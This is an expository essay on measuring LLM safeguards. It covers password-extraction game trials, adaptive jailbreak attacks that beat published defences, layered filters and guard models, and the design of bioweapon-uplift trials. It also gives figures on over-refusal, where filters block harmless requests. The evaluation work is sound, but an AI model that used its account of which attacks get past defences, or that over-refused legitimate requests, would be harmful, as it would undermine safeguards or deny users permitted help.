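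Random ordering allows a fair comparison of the three middle defences, but only for the first one each player faced. The published rates cover all sessions, including those of players who had already beaten one or two other middle defences. Suppose there are two defences and half the players are skilled. Skilled players beat both defences, while unskilled players beat the easy one half the time and never beat the hard one. Among players facing their first defence, 25 percent fail on the easy one and 50 percent on the hard one. If 100 players start with each and the winners then try the other, the overall failure rates are 17 and 43 percent, which makes both defences look weaker than they are against newcomers. Pfister and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could probably redo the comparison using only the first middle defence each player faced.

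Comparisons between models at the middle levels are even less reliable. With the summariser, 64 percent of the players who reached C1 failed there with GPT-3.5, and 55 percent with GPT-4o-mini. The weak prompt had already eliminated more players with GPT-4o-mini, so those who remained were probably better, and the difference in failure rates doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was safer. A fair comparison would count everyone assigned to each model, including those who never reached C1.

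The trial also lacks a fair comparison with an undefended model. Everyone played Level A first, as a tutorial, so its players were less practised and less selected than those at any later level.

### Other reasons for failure

Between 10 and 17 percent of players failed at level A, where the model gives the password to anyone who asks. They had presumably misunderstood the game or lost interest. Players must have lost interest at later levels too, and we can't tell from the data which players did so and which tried everything they could think of. Someone playing a free game will probably give up sooner than someone who badly wants a weapon.

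Players could also leave the trial for the classic version of Gandalf. Even when the trial was the default for every visitor, it received only about 30 percent of prompts. Players who stayed may have been unusually patient, or may not have noticed that they could leave.

Anyone who reached D had practised on five other levels, and some players may have known the classic game, which had been online since May 2023. Random ordering spreads this practice evenly over the middle defences on average, but the practice may not help equally against each one, since beating the text check may teach a player little about beating the strong prompt.

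Each level also displayed a hint. At C1, players facing the general chatbot learned from the hint that the system checks its answer for the password, whereas at C3 they learned only that the model had detailed instructions and information about some of the tricks players might try. The C1 hint is more useful to an attacker, so the trial compared defences together with their hints. A defence that attackers have to discover for themselves might do better. Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming results can't be interpreted without the instructions participants received, and Pfister and colleagues do print every hint.

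They also warn against using the results to rank types of defence, because they put more work into the strong prompt than into the checker. A better checker might have beaten the strong prompt.

Two software bugs may have added to the strong prompt's lead. Until 21 October, more than halfway through the trial, the strong prompt for the general chatbot contained a wrong password alongside the right one. A player who extracted the wrong one would have entered it without success and might have given up. Pfister and colleagues believe this made no significant difference but didn't investigate. In the summariser, the examples given to the model at B, C1 and C2 were formatted differently from players' messages, which may have weakened those levels but not C3.

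The researchers also had a commercial interest in the subject, because they worked at Lakera, a company that develops defences for AI systems. In an article about the study, Lakera says that static defences are no longer enough and that defences must adapt to attackers. The evidence for that conclusion comes from a replay of recorded sessions, described below, not from the randomised part of the study. The published data and code make the work easier to check than most companies' tests of their own products.

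The failure rates are now mainly of historical interest because all three models date from 2024. The design, including its mistakes, is more useful to anyone planning another trial.

### Sending the same prompts to every defence

The game tested each prompt against only one defence, so the trial couldn't show whether another defence would also have stopped it. To find out, Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from every middle-level session with the general and restricted chatbots. They removed duplicates and tested each remaining prompt against the weak prompt and all three middle defences, keeping the application and model the same. They discarded any that the weak prompt blocked.

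Of the remaining prompts, 87 percent were blocked by at least one of the three middle defences, but only 14.5 percent were blocked by all three. For that 14.5 percent, no single defence was necessary, because either of the others would have been enough. For most of the rest, the outcome depended on which defences were running. Pfister and colleagues conclude that the defences catch different attacks and are worth combining.

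The conclusion is plausible, but the choice of prompts exaggerates the differences between the defences. The last prompt of a winning session had just got past one of the three, so the three would seldom all block it. Discarding the attacks that the weak prompt blocked also removed the easiest ones, which all three would probably have stopped. A random sample of attacks would therefore show more overlap than 14.5 percent.

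The outcome was also measured less exactly than in the game. A program counted a prompt as blocked if the reply matched one of a list of stock refusals. It may have counted some prompts as unblocked when the reply neither refused nor revealed the password.

Combining defences can also block legitimate requests. The researchers wrote 60 legitimate requests that looked suspicious, such as questions about codes and passwords. Blocking a request whenever any of the three defences flagged it stopped about 38 percent of these. Blocking only when all three flagged it stopped about 1 percent, but let through 85 percent of the attacks.

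### Ending a session after repeated blocks

Most players tried several prompts that failed before finding one that worked. A system that counts blocked prompts could use those failures to identify an attacker and end the session before a prompt succeeds.

Pfister and colleagues tested this idea on the hardest cases, the successful sessions in which no middle defence blocked the final prompt. They sent every prompt from these sessions through the defences and counted the blocks. With the combined defence and a limit of three blocks, the system would have ended 75 percent of the sessions in time.

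This figure applies to people who didn't know about the limit, because the players wrote their prompts when being blocked had no penalty. If they had known about a limit, they might have sent fewer careless prompts or opened a new session after the second block. A trial could measure this effect by randomly giving some players a limit and others none.

The effect on legitimate users depends heavily on what they ask. With GPT-4o-mini, the combined defence wrongly blocked 2.2 percent of ordinary requests and 32 percent of suspicious-looking ones. If blocks are independent, as the researchers assumed, a limit of three blocks per session would end about one in a thousand sessions of ten ordinary requests and about two thirds of sessions of ten suspicious-looking ones. A company whose customers work in computer security might find such a limit unworkable.

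### Later contests

As of December 2026, no later red-teaming study appears to have randomly assigned people to different safeguards. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It used another Gandalf game and randomly assigned 947 players to one of seven models, which each player kept throughout. But players again had to pass the defences in order, as a series of levels. Everyone also competed on one leaderboard, so players with a well-defended model were at a disadvantage and had more reason to quit.

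*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98 percent solved the introductory task and 34 percent solved the last one. The tasks differed in more than their defences, so the drop can't be attributed to any one safeguard.

A contest with more than 500 participants came closer to isolating the safeguard's effect. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) offered the same task with and without a defence, hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defence might be present. Attacks succeeded more often with the defence on in 17 of the 30 model and defence pairings they report. The success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3 percent without a defence and 23.8 percent with a detector called PromptGuard.

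These defences may have helped some attackers, but there are simpler explanations. Nasr and colleagues don't describe any random assignment, so better players may have spent more time on the defended versions. The success rates are also based on submissions rather than people. Because the contest awarded prizes for the shortest successful prompt, people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. If they did this more on the defended task, its success rate would rise even if the defence had helped nobody. Randomly assigning attackers and counting how many succeeded would have ruled out both explanations.

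Studies of dangerous capabilities often use random assignment, but usually to decide who gets a model rather than which safeguards the model has. For example, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gave half of its 157 participants access to AI tools. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) varies the safeguards on a biology assistant, but measures the results on benchmark questions rather than with people.

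### A trial for a dangerous capability

A trial of a safeguard against, say, help with biological weapons could combine the two approaches. It would need at least four arms:

| Arm | What participants can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | The internet only |
| 2 | The internet and the model with all safeguards off |
| 3 | The internet and the model with every safeguard except the one being tested |
| 4 | The internet and the model with all safeguards on |

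Comparing arms 1 and 2 would show whether the model provides any dangerous help. Comparing arms 2 and 4 would show how much of the harm the full set of safeguards prevents. Comparing arms 3 and 4 would show what the tested safeguard adds to the others, and the bounds on PN and PS would apply to the success rates in those two arms. To learn what the tested safeguard can do alone, researchers would need a fifth arm with only that safeguard on.

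Existing trials often lack the later arms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic had groups of 8 to 10 people draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Such a trial can show that the model is dangerous without safeguards, but not that the safeguards work.

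The trial should randomise by person or team. Any practice should come before assignment and use a different model, so that nobody has to beat one defence to reach another. If 40 percent of people succeed in arm 2 and 15 percent in arm 4, about 50 people per arm would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the protected model still helps slightly, with 15 percent succeeding compared with 10 percent using the internet alone, the trial would need nearly 700 people per arm for the same chance of detecting it.

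Participants are difficult to keep in their assigned trial arms when they can easily use other AI models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that bonuses for good performance can encourage them to break the rules. In a safeguard trial, participants blocked by a filter have a particularly strong reason to try another model. Supervised sessions on the researchers' own computers would reduce the problem.

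Few dangerous tasks have an answer as easy to verify as a password, so experts would have to grade the work without knowing which arm it came from. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) graded attack plans this way in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, with separate scores for accuracy, completeness and the chance of success at each step. They also recommend setting the threshold for a worrying result before the trial begins.

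One part of the trial's design has the same weakness as Gandalf's levels. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, but no group spent a second day revising without the model. Any improvement may therefore be partly due to the extra day.

Participants should work on a harmless stand-in task that requires similar skills to the harmful one, such as growing a safe microbe instead of a pathogen. If the task is too easy, the internet-only group will also succeed, and the trial won't show whether AI access helps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests making the task harder with time limits, incomplete reagents or mislabelled samples, and measuring success at several points.

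A filter built to catch dangerous requests will ignore a harmless task. Gandalf solved this by making the password forbidden. Developers could build a version of their filter that treats the stand-in topic as dangerous, using the same methods and amount of work. The trial would then test how the filter is made rather than the exact filter in use. To check whether the two filters perform similarly, researchers could send written requests to each, dangerous ones to the real filter and harmless ones about the stand-in topic to the copy, and compare how many each catches.

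The arms with safeguards removed are the hardest to justify ethically, because they give people access to a model that may provide dangerous help. Researchers should restrict that access to vetted participants, log everything and stop anyone who strays from the stand-in task. Participants also need protection. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that red-teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety concern, and draws on professions such as acting and content moderation for ways to help. Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. Bazinska and colleagues released most of the attacks they collected but withheld the most effective ones. Researchers testing real safeguards would have even more reason to do the same.

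## Testing layers alone, together and against adaptive attackers

Developers usually run several safeguards at once. Comparing a model that has all of them with one that has none shows their combined effect, but not which safeguards produced it. To find that out, researchers need a factorial design, which tests every combination of settings. With refusal training and an output filter, there are four test conditions: neither safeguard, only the filter, only refusal training, and both.

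Researchers can run written attacks in all four arms, but each human attacker should face only one. The Gandalf trial doesn't fairly compare the combined defence with its parts, because players reached the combined defence only after beating the parts.

### Redundant and complementary layers

Suppose two developers each run this experiment and get the following harm rates:

| Safeguards on | First developer | Second developer |
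|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only the filter | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Only refusal training | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The first developer's layers are redundant. Removing both the filter and refusal training from the full system raises the harm rate from 0.08 to 0.60, but removing only the filter raises it to 0.12, and removing only refusal training raises it to 0.10. Each layer therefore seems to matter little when it is removed alone.

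The second developer's layers are complementary. Either layer alone lowers the harm rate only from 0.60 to 0.50, but together they lower it to 0.05, so both are needed to reach that rate.

How good the filter looks therefore depends on how the developer tests it. Adding it to an unprotected model cuts the harm rate by 50 percentage points for the first developer and 10 for the second. Removing it from the full system raises the harm rate by 4 points for the first developer and 45 for the second. The bounds from the two-arm experiment give the first developer's filter a probability of sufficiency (PS) of at least 0.83 on the unprotected model, but a probability of necessity (PN) of at most 0.13 in the full system. For the second developer, PS could be as low as 0.17, while PN is at least 0.47. The effect of one safeguard depends on whether the other is in place, which statisticians call an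 interaction.

Detecting a small difference between arms takes many attackers. About a dozen per arm would usually be enough to distinguish 0.60 from 0.08, but the first developer would need nearly 900 per arm for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 0.12 from 0.08. A small experiment could easily miss the contribution of a redundant layer.

The number of arms also doubles with each added safeguard, so testing every combination of seven would require 128 arms. In practice, researchers have to choose which combinations to run. The unprotected model and the full system are essential, and researchers should also test each safeguard alone and the full system without it.

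### Why the "but for" test fails under redundancy

If the first developer's experiment used written attacks, and each layer passes or blocks an attack regardless of what the other does, then 40 of every 100 attacks fail even without safeguards and 8 get past both layers. Of the other 52, the filter stops 4 that refusal training would miss, refusal training stops 2 that the filter would miss, and either layer alone would stop the remaining 46.

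Those 46 cases are a problem for the "but for" test. Neither layer was necessary to stop them, so by this test neither prevented the harm, even though the two together did.

Lawyers have long faced the same difficulty. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe two fires that merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither was necessary, and under the "but for" test neither caused the damage.

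One solution is to remove both fires, or both safeguards, at once. This shows that the pair mattered, but the same method can credit a safeguard that did nothing. Suppose the system also has a malware detector and the attacker wants a chemical weapon. Removing all three safeguards lets the attack through, so the test would give the malware detector part of the credit for stopping it, even though it doesn't detect chemical weapons requests. Wright and Puppe make this objection to any test that groups causes together.

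In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie considers a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because a fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a working sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a cause an inus condition, an acronym for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

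Mackie's account of what causes a particular event still doesn't cover redundancy, because it requires that no other sufficient set of conditions was present. He accepted this, writing that if two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, we would ordinarily hesitate to say that either one caused the death.

The legal scholar Richard Wright removed the restriction in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under his test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that were actually present and were together sufficient for the outcome. Each of the merged fires is a cause under this test, because it could have destroyed the house without the other fire when combined with the fuel, oxygen and wind, which could not have done so alone.

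The same reasoning applies to safeguards. A filter can get credit for stopping an attack if some set of the running safeguards stops the attack with the filter but not without it. For the 46 attacks, the filter alone is such a set. For an attack that only both layers together can stop, the set is the filter and refusal training. The malware detector gets no credit for stopping a request for a chemical weapon, because adding it to any set of safeguards doesn't change whether the request is stopped.

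The order in which the layers act also matters. Wright and Puppe point out that if the first of two fires destroys a house before the second arrives, only the first is a cause of the destruction. Layered safeguards usually act in sequence too. If the model refuses a request, the output filter never receives a harmful answer, so the refusal stops the attack and the filter is a backup. If an input filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, refusal training is the backup.

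A log of which layer acted can therefore show what stopped a particular attack, but not what would have happened without that layer. In the first developer's log, refusal training would account for 48 of the 52 stopped attacks and the filter for only 4, even though the filter would have caught 46 of those 48 if refusal training had not stopped them first.

### How often two layers miss the same attack

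Layering helps most when the layers miss different attacks. If each of two layers lets through 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1 percent get through both. If both layers miss the same attacks, 10 percent still get through, the same as with one layer.

For two layers that see the same input, the share of attacks that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

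where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that get past each layer and r is the correlation between their failures. The first term is the share we would expect if the failures were independent. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, so multiplying it by r gives the covariance, which is the extra share of joint failures.

If both rates are 0.1, the square root is 0.09. The share that gets past both layers is 0.01 if r is 0, and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055 if r is 0.5. In the second case, a developer who multiplied the two failure rates together would understate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

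For example, the first developer's filter misses 10 of the 60 attacks that work on the unprotected model, and its refusal training misses 12. If these failures were independent, only 2 attacks would get past both. In fact 8 do, a correlation of 0.67.

Layers can fail together because some requests are easier to disguise than others, or because one layer depends on another. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, describe an early design in which a classifier labelled requests as risky or safe, and the other defences were applied only to the risky ones. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe. These accounted for 73 percent of the successful attacks, because requests that the classifier missed faced no other defence. The researchers abandoned the design and applied their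 defences to every request.

The formula can't explain the second developer's results. On its own, that developer's filter or refusal training stops only 10 of the 60 attacks. If the attacks were fixed and each layer either passed or blocked them, the two layers together could stop at most 20, leaving a harm rate of at least 0.40 rather than 0.05. Results like these can arise if attackers switch to whichever route a single layer leaves open, as in the earlier example of written instructions and software. A developer who tests only with fixed prompts could therefore miss that two layers prevent much more harm together than their separate results suggest.

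### Seven safeguards on two small models

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note that security researchers routinely recommend layering safeguards without having measured whether any two fail on different attacks. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model that refuses relatively little, and repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more.

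They used 100 harmful requests and ran each attack three times from scratch, for 300 attempts per safeguard. They also used two automated attacks, both of which adapted to the safeguard they faced. One evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the other only 24. On Vicuna, the attack success rates were:

| Safeguard | How it works | 720 candidates | 24 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
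| None | | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard model | A separate language model judges requests and answers | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Perturbation vote | The model answers several altered copies of the request, and the majority decides | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity | 0.73 | 0.21 |
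| Token check | Blocks unusual-looking text | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Early-layer probe | Like the other probe, but at an earlier stage of processing | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The guard model looks nearly sufficient alone against the larger attack, since it prevented at least 96 percent of the attack's successes. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference.

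Against the smaller attack, the guard model prevented only about 13 percent of successes. That is 9 fewer successes in 300 attempts than with no defence, a difference that could easily be chance. This attack did better against the guard than the larger one did, even though its budget was thirty times smaller. The refusal prompt, which had seemed useless, prevented about two thirds of the smaller attack's successes. Testing with only one of the attacks would therefore have led to recommending the wrong safeguard against the other.

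The figures probably understate how much the safeguards helped, because attacks on each safeguard started from prompts that the attack on the undefended model had already found, and so had more time to search. The automated grading was also noisy. Two graders agreed on only 78 to 87 percent of a sample of answers from Vicuna. That is enough agreement to trust a drop from 0.74 to 0.03, but not to rank safeguards that differ by a few points.

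#### Three ways to measure joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse, none of which determines the others. Researchers can attack each safeguard separately and check whether the same requests get through, even if the successful prompts differ. They can send identical prompts to every safeguard, which is the situation the formula describes. Or they can attack the combined system, which is what a real attacker faces.

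When the safeguards were attacked separately, the failures of the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because the results of repeated runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind it ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

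Most of the correlation seems to arise because some requests are more likely to be answered than others, whichever safeguard is used. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded on the undefended model removed 71 percent of the correlation. The safeguards do not fail independently, but the experiment provides no evidence that the particular pairings are the cause. Without the control runs, the researchers might have concluded that most of their safeguards shared a weakness.

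The same control applies to a claim by Bayoumi and colleagues, who tested two defences that add instructions to the prompt. They report that 73 percent of the harmful requests that got past the first defence also got past the second, and conclude that the two fail on largely the same requests. But the second defence failed on 60 percent of all requests, so we would expect a figure of 60 percent even if the failures were independent. The implied correlation between the failures is only about 0.3.

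Low correlations can be just as misleading, because two layers can have a correlation of 1 only if their failure rates are equal. With failure rates of 0.03 and 0.74, the maximum is about 0.10. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low figures mostly reflect how rarely the guard failed, so they are weak evidence that it catches what the other layers miss.

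In the second kind of test, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 prompts to every safeguard. The results of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe were perfectly correlated, but only because neither blocked anything. The researchers therefore recommend also sending the prompts to the undefended model to see which safeguards change the outcome.

This check helps show whether a safeguard is necessary. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64 percent), but the results with and without it had a correlation of 0.965. Almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed without it. A developer might still advertise the block rate, even though the probe was hardly ever necessary.

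The perturbation vote may even have helped some attacks on Llama 2. Of 100 attack prompts developed against the vote, 23 succeeded only with it on and 12 only with it off. That difference could be chance, and there was almost no difference (11 against 9) for prompts developed against the undefended model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adding a safeguard never helps an attack when the safeguard changes the model's answers rather than only blocking them.

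#### The combined system

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the larger attack against the safeguards in combination. If we treat the guard model as one layer and the other six safeguards as another, the results for Vicuna form a factorial table. The last column is the share of 100 harmless requests that got no answer.

| Safeguards on | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.08 |
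| Only the guard model | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Only the other six | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| All seven | 0.02 | 0.83 |

Against this attack, the guard model is both necessary and close to sufficient. Adding the other six lowers successes from 9 to 7 in 300 attempts but more than triples false refusals. They might help more against the smaller attack, which the guard model mostly fails to stop, but the study has no results for the combined system against it.

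The combined system also did worse than the separate tests predicted. When the researchers attacked the six weaker safeguards one at a time, 47 percent of attempts got past all of them, compared with 57 percent when they attacked the six as a unit. Four pairs of safeguards also did worse than predicted, and none of these pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

False refusals showed the same pattern. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change how the model answers, so together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone.

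Both target models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, so they are old and small by 2026 standards. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their results may not hold for the largest models or for commercial systems. They chose Vicuna as the main target because it is weak, and researchers can't measure whether safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail. On Llama 2, the larger attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests without any added safeguard, and the control correlation varied too much between runs, from 0.17 to 0.50, to be a useful basis for comparison. The specific rates are therefore a poor guide to current products, but researchers need a control, a second attack and a test of the whole system whatever the model's size.

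### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Both of those attacks adapted to the safeguard, but developers often test with fixed prompts, which can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues beat 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

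Bayoumi and colleagues measured the gap for a two-layer defence. The input layer marks the user's message as text to read rather than instructions to follow, and reminds the model of its safety obligations. In the output layer, the same model rereads its answer in a fresh conversation and replaces it with a refusal if the answer seems harmful.

They compared a fixed set of prompts, each tried once, with an automated attacker that had ten attempts at each request. In a third condition, the attacker also had ten attempts but never saw the model's replies and learned only that each attempt had failed. The results for 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were:

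| Attack | Successes without the defence | Successes with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, one try | 33 | 11 | 67% |
| Ten tries, replies hidden | 70 | 41 | 41% |
| Ten tries, replies visible | 72 | 48 | 33% |

The relative reduction, which is the lower bound for PS, is half as large against the adaptive attacker (last row) as against fixed prompts (first row). A developer who reported only the first row would overstate the protection against an adaptive attacker by a factor of two.

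The defence nevertheless prevented about as many successes against the stronger attacker (24) as against the weaker one (22). Far fewer of the stronger attacker's attempts failed, so those 24 are a larger share of the failures, and the lower bound for PN rises from 0.25 (22 of 89) to 0.46 (24 of 52). Against the stronger attacker, the defence was less sufficient but may well have been necessary for a larger share of the failures.

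Most of the rise in attack success came from having more attempts. Seeing the replies added 2 successes without the defence and 7 with it, and neither difference is statistically significant. So making refusals less informative would probably not have helped much against this attacker, but limiting the number of attempts might have. A more skilful attacker might learn more from the replies.

The gap between results against fixed prompts and the adaptive attacker depends on the model. On the full set of 300 requests, the defence reduced attack success on Qwen by 71 percent against fixed prompts and 39 percent against the adaptive attacker. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, the reductions were 82 and 75 percent. The output layer may explain some of this difference, because each model had to recognise the harm in its own answers.

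Testing with fixed prompts can also rank safeguards wrongly. On Llama, fixed prompts succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against a defence that only reminds the model of its safety obligations, and 7.0 percent against one that only marks the user's message. With an adaptive attacker, the rates were 16.3 and 31.3 percent respectively. A developer who relied on the fixed-prompt results might have chosen the defence that the adaptive attacker beat almost twice as often.

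The study comes close to a factorial design but did not test the output layer alone. On Qwen, the success rate with fixed prompts was 34.0 percent with neither layer, 18.3 percent with only the input layer and 9.7 percent with both. The researchers got the last two figures from the same answers, by recording those that the output layer blocked and, for the 18.3 percent figure, scoring them as if the user had received them. We therefore know that the output layer adds something to the input layer, but not whether the input layer adds anything to the output layer.

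### The cost in false refusals

A filter that blocks every request is sufficient against any attacker but useless, because it also blocks harmless requests. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics, such as a request for the history of bomb technology. PromptGuard flagged all the harmful requests and, to two decimal places, all the harmless ones. LlamaGuard flagged 96 percent of the harmful requests and only 6 percent of the harmless ones.

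In the same study's tests with attack prompts, PromptGuard appeared to be one of the best filters and usually let nothing through. Xin and colleagues note that it flags too much, but a reader couldn't tell this from the attack results alone.

A useful baseline is a filter that blocks requests at random. One that blocks 40 percent of all requests will stop about 40 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on a single try, along with 40 percent of legitimate requests. A filter is worth having only if it blocks a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones. The difference between the two shares is 90 percentage points for LlamaGuard and zero for PromptGuard.

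Even a good filter can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. At LlamaGuard's measured rates, the filter would block 96 of them and about 6,000 harmless requests. The real number of harmless requests blocked would probably be much lower, since few ordinary requests resemble the ones in the test. A developer should therefore measure false refusals on ordinary traffic as well as on deliberately difficult requests.

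Researchers should report both harm and false refusals for each arm of a factorial experiment, because the layer that prevents the most harm may not be the one that causes the most false refusals. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a two-layer defence on 250 safe prompts written to look dangerous. False refusals rose from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 percent on Llama. The researchers attribute most of these refusals to the input layer, because the output layer caused only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama.

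That comparison leaves out the prompts that the models refused without any defence, 24 on Qwen and 20 on Llama. The defence therefore added about 25 false refusals on Qwen, probably most of them from the output layer, and about 44 on Llama, nearly all from the input layer. The layer that causes fewer false refusals seems to differ between the models, and testing the output layer alone would have shown this directly.

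Extra protection also tends to add more false refusals for each point it takes off attack success. Against the adaptive attacker on Qwen, the safety reminder alone lowered attack success by 11.7 points for each point of false refusals it added, while the full two-layer defence lowered it by 2.9.

This gives developers a reason to remove redundant layers. The first developer's filter lowers the harm rate by only 4 points when refusal training is on, and might block many legitimate users. But the filter's effect is that small only if refusal training keeps working as well as it did in the experiment. If attackers found a reliable way around refusal training, the harm rate would be about 0.10 with the filter and 0.60 without it. Before removing the filter, the developer should find out how likely that is, ideally by giving adaptive attackers time to try to defeat refusal training with the filter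 off.

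## Comparing models trained with and without the safeguard

Refusal training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so a developer can't switch it off as they could a filter. The comparison is therefore with a second model, trained the same way but without refusal training. Researchers have to train that model or find one close to it.

The two models should differ only in the safeguard, so the rest of the training data, the computing power and every other training step should be the same. The developer also has to decide what, if anything, to put in the safeguard's place. If refusal examples make up 5 percent of the last stage of training, dropping them leaves a model with slightly less training. Replacing them with ordinary requests keeps the amount of training the same but gives the model extra practice at doing what users ask.

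### Choosing the comparison model

| Comparison model | What differs besides refusal training | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | It has had no training in following instructions | Harm without refusal training looks too low |
| Helpful-only model | It has had training to answer harmful requests | Harm without refusal training looks too high |
| Another released chat model | Unknown | Unpredictable |
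| Matched run | Only whatever replaces the refusal examples | Small |

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may respond to a harmful request with rambling or more questions. This offers no protection once the developer has trained the model to follow instructions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Base LLMs refuse too* that small edits to the prompt can change a base model's answers a lot.

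Training a helpful-only model, like the one Clymer and colleagues use, does more than leave out refusal training. A model with neither helpful-only nor refusal training would probably refuse some requests, so comparing against a helpful-only model overstates how often refusal training is necessary. A helpful-only model is better suited to testing what the model can do, but it may still not show everything. A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues argues that red-teamers would have to train the model towards their own goal to bring out its full capabilities.

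Released chat models are convenient, but outsiders seldom know how the developer trained them. For this reason, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) relies mainly on models that the researchers trained themselves from base models. It also reports that one released model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70 percent of the harmful requests in a benchmark.

The cleanest comparison is between models trained identically except for the safeguard. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made a similarly matched comparison in mathematics in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They trained copies of the open model Olmo-3-7B from the same saved checkpoint, with the same recipe, data order and random seed. Most of the worked reasoning in the training text began with "okay", and for one copy they replaced that word with "chicken" throughout the text. When both models were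 made to begin their answers with "Chicken", the ordinary copy solved 2.4 percent of a set of maths problems and the edited copy solved 37.2 percent. A developer could make the same kind of comparison with refusal examples, if it were willing to pay for the extra training run.

### The training run is the unit

Suppose a developer trains one model with refusal training and one without, then sends each 10,000 harmful requests. The developer will know very precisely how much these two models differ, but not how much another pair would, because a random seed determines parts of training such as the order of the examples. The experiment therefore has one independent observation per arm, however many requests the developer sends.

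*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five models that differ only in their random seed. In the most extreme case, a harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five models. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04, so two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by as much as 0.11. A developer who found a difference of that size between a model trained with the safeguard and one trained without it couldn't rule out chance as the cause.

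The variation between training runs is often smaller. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 percentage points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, and 8 points in the refusal rate on a test of harmless requests. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of an identical setup had refusal rates 20 points apart, but the test had only ten prompts, so the gap came from two answers.

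The obvious remedy is to repeat the training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that separating the effect of a pretraining run from the effect of its data requires two runs on the same data. With several runs, researchers can calculate the uncertainty using the method in *The MultiBERTs* (2021). They repeatedly draw random samples of both the training runs and the test questions, recalculating the difference between the arms each time. The spread of these differences reflects chance variation in both the runs and the questions. The method can't measure variation between runs if each arm has only one.

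One run per arm can still be enough if the difference is very large, since a gap of 40 points is unlikely to be due to the random seed alone. A developer deciding whether to release a model may also care more about that model than about the training recipe. Most developers can't afford to pretrain a large model twice, but they can start several refusal-training runs from the same pretrained model. The results would then apply to that pretrained model, and perhaps not to the next one.

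### Training on the answer instead of the request

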